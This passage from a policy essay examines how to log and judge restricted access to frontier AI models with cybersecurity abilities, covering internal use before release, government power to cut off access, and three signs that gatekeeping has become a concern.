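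Three of the five delays in the first table ended on the thirteenth day, so an alarm in the first two weeks would usually have been false. An observer could therefore mark new restrictions in the log as provisional for 30 days, unless there is already evidence of harm or favouritism.

### Missed cases

A company can give the public wide access to one model while using a stronger one internally. On 8 November, anyone could buy Fable 5.1, and a log of public products would have shown nothing unusual. The next day, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and said the new models had already helped its engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. Its engineers had therefore been doing work that customers couldn't do with the model on sale.

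Google's public record has the same weakness, because it doesn't show when Google's own teams began using Carbon. Those teams sometimes used it for days at a time on one engineering problem. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said that its researchers and models were "working hand in hand to advance capabilities faster" (Hindustan Times). Carbon reached the public 13 days after it reached the first outside defenders, but that figure measures only the gap between two groups outside Google.

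Launch posts are a useful source of these cases because companies like to describe what a new model did for them before release. An observer should log every such example with the earliest date it implies. This method finds only models that the company eventually announces. GPT-6.1 Astra and the three unreleased models that METR disclosed have no row in the first table because the public dates don't show when staff first used them.

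The indicator also misses the power to cut users off. On 11 June, Fable 5 was available worldwide without individual approval, and each of the four measures would have suggested wide access, but a day later nobody could use it. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch".

A log can include this by recording who could end access tomorrow, how much notice they must give and how long users would need to switch to something else. For Fable since July, the entry would list both Anthropic and the Commerce Department as able to end access. The notice period and switching time depend on the user. A programmer may need an afternoon to move to another model, while a hospital that has built Fable into its records system may need months.

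### Which signs should raise concern

Concern is justified when three signs occur together:

1. The people denied a capability have no adequate substitute for several months.
2. The gatekeeper or its allies use the capability for something that the safety reason doesn't require.
3. No outsider can inspect the decision and reverse it.

Each sign is common and often innocent by itself. A new model has no equal for a while, developers use their own products, and many honest companies decide appeals internally. Together, the signs mean that a group has an advantage, is using it and can keep it without having to answer to anyone.

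Independent researchers clearly face the first sign in exploit writing in late 2026. The second is milder, and appears because some of the first partners sell security products and gained experience that their competitors couldn't. The third is strongest on the government's side, where the review framework, the list of trusted partners and the permitted government uses are secret. This secrecy makes the government's role more worrying than Anthropic's, even though Anthropic controls the model day to day.

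The third sign would be less concerning if an independent party took over admissions. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body with public and private members might be best suited to host large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. In October, it put the programme under its own verification system instead.

The most useful new evidence would be a test of what Gemini 4 Carbon does for an ordinary paying customer. Carbon scored 54.8% on the cybersecurity test ExploitGym, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 42.4%, but customers benefit from that ability only if Google's safeguards let their requests through. An independent tester could run the version on sale through the tasks that Anthropic reserves for Red Team customers. If Carbon completed about as many as those customers can, there would be little reason to worry about Anthropic having exclusive control, but attackers could buy the same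 ability for $100 a month.
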